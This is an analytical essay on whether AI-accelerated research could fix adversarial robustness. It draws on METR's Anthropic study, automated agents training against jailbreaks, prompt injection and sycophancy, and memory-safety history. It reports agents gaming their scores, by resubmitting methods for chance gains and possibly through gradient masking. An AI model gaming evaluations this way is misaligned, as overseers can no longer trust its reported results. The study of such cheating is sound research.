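METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

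Computing power may explain some of the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that counting this brings AI's share below half. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

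Those figures concern how capable the models are, and safety research could be different. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested it on ten known faults of language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the distance to perfection that the method had covered:

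(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents improved on the original model for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

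These improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents covered 23.3% and 29.4% of the distance to a perfect score. The jailbreak tests used three fixed types of attack, which matters more for the comparison with image classifiers. Chen and colleagues also checked the results on a hidden test and with an automated auditor that holds conversations with the model, but nobody designed an attack specifically to defeat the new training methods. Many image defenses looked good at this stage of testing and later failed.

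### Why robust classifiers have not made a similar jump

Recent results in mathematics show how quickly AI models can now improve on a hard benchmark. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, contains research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of them, according to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on a revised version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the model solved 40 of the 41 private ones, or 97.6%. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one within days, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

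Published figures for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers hardly changed over about the same period. The best well-supported figure is still the 74.97% from early 2025.

This is partly because the two benchmarks measure different things. FrontierMath tests the AI model itself, so better models automatically score higher. Robust accuracy is measured on a separate, much smaller network that someone has to design and train, so a better language model can raise it only by doing successful research.

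AI has done worse on research questions, whose answers nobody knows, than on problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four models settled none. Much larger efforts have since succeeded on open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, so this result doesn't show a limit on what AI can do. But it does suggest that near-perfect scores on problems with known answers overstate how quickly AI will solve open ones.

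Feedback is also less reliable than in mathematics, where an answer to a FrontierMath problem is right or wrong and a computer-checked proof stays correct. A robust accuracy score rises when the network improves, but also when the attack becomes less effective. An agent told to maximize the AutoAttack score could easily rediscover gradient masking and report a record score. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. To guard against masking, developers would have to pair the agent with another that invents new attacks on each defense. Agents had already broken a few real defenses by early 2025.

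Testing each idea also takes time. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try a new idea about every half hour, but training the network that set the CIFAR-10 record in 2024 would take a single fast graphics processor about a month. Agents can test ideas on smaller networks first, but an idea that helps a small network may not help a large one.

It is also quite possible that nobody has seriously tried. Researchers had largely moved on to language models by the time AI agents became good at research, and the companies with the best agents have little reason to have them work on image classifiers. If that is the main explanation, the lack of a jump is almost no evidence about whether AI could produce one. Giving a team of current agents the CIFAR-10 problem, plenty of computing power and a rival team of attackers would settle much of the question.

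Such a trial might still produce only small gains. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents tended to settle on whatever method dominated the literature, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Sticking to the dominant method is a good way to tune adversarial training, but Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law suggests that matching human performance will take better algorithms, which may require abandoning adversarial training.

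### An example with faster research

To estimate how much time faster research would save, we can define a fix as 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about the estimated human level. This definition is lenient, since it covers only tiny images and one kind of change to them.

Three crude methods give starting estimates. The duration rule gives even odds of a fix within 13 more years. Extending the pace since 2020, about 2.2 points a year, in a straight line from 74.97% gives 6.7 years to reach 90%. If the remaining gap to 90% instead keeps shrinking by about 11% a year, as it did between 2020 and 2024, it will take 24 years to get within one point.

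If research goes twice as fast, each of these times halves. But making *researchers* faster is not the same as making *research* faster, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's for this:

progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45

With ten times the labor and the same amount of computing, progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. It takes ten times as much of both to go ten times as fast.

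| Years to a fix | Today's pace | Research 2 times as fast | 10 times the labor, same computing | Research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration rule, even odds | 13 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Straight line to 90% | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Shrinking gap, to 89% | 24 | 12 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The third column may be the most realistic for a problem that few companies care about, because AI labor is getting cheap and nobody is likely to buy ten times the computing. It also resembles what may be happening at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI has to speed up the company's researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. She reasons that doubling the pace requires software to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor if labor and computing for experiments matter equally.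 Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure further. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, though staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

The rows in the table are not forecasts. The last two are based on the assumption that recent methods will keep working, but by the scaling law those methods would need far more computing than any plausible speedup in labor would provide. If the fix depends on a new idea, the work could go slowly for years and then be finished in a month.

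A shorter wait also helps only if the danger doesn't arrive sooner too. If a safety problem would take ten years to fix at the old pace and a dangerous system is eight years away, the fix comes two years late. If AI makes safety and capabilities research ten times as fast, the fix takes 12 months and the system arrives in just under ten months, so the fix is still late. If only capabilities research doubles in speed, the system arrives after four years and the fix is six years late.

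Chen and colleagues worry about this last case because capability research gets quicker and clearer feedback than alignment research. Companies could also slow capability research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration at the time.

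### Finding a remedy and getting people to use it

The 13 years cover only the search for a fix. People would then have to adopt any fix that is found, and adoption can take even longer, as it has for memory-safety bugs.

A program with a memory-safety bug can read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. If it copies 300 characters into a space meant for 100, the other 200 overwrite whatever comes next, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may take control of the computer. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, exploited a bug of this kind. Programming languages that prevent most such bugs already existed by then, and Java, which also prevents them, came into wide use from 1995. Yet Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year still came from memory-safety bugs.

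Safer languages were slow to spread because programs in the older languages C and C++ often ran faster, and companies had enormous amounts of working code in them. Rewriting that code was expensive and risked new errors. Google eventually reduced the expense for its Android phone software by using safer languages mostly for new code and leaving much of the old code alone. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

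Adversarial examples can be easier to find than bugs in conventional software, but they are harder to fix. Carlini says that, as a security researcher, he was surprised that gradient descent could find a network's errors almost automatically, because people had to hunt for the bugs in a compiled C++ program one by one. Programmers can usually correct a memory bug with a few lines of code, and using a safer language prevents most of the others. An adversarial example can't be traced to a line of code that a developer could correct, and no known way of building the network prevents the rest without a large loss of accuracy.

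Adoption of a fix could be faster for AI than it was for C and C++. A company that runs its own model can replace it for every user in a day, and the big developers already release new models every few months. Copies of published models are harder to replace, since their developers can't recall them. Much would also depend on the fix's drawbacks. Adversarial training is already available, but few companies would accept lower accuracy on unaltered images to stop an attack they have never seen.
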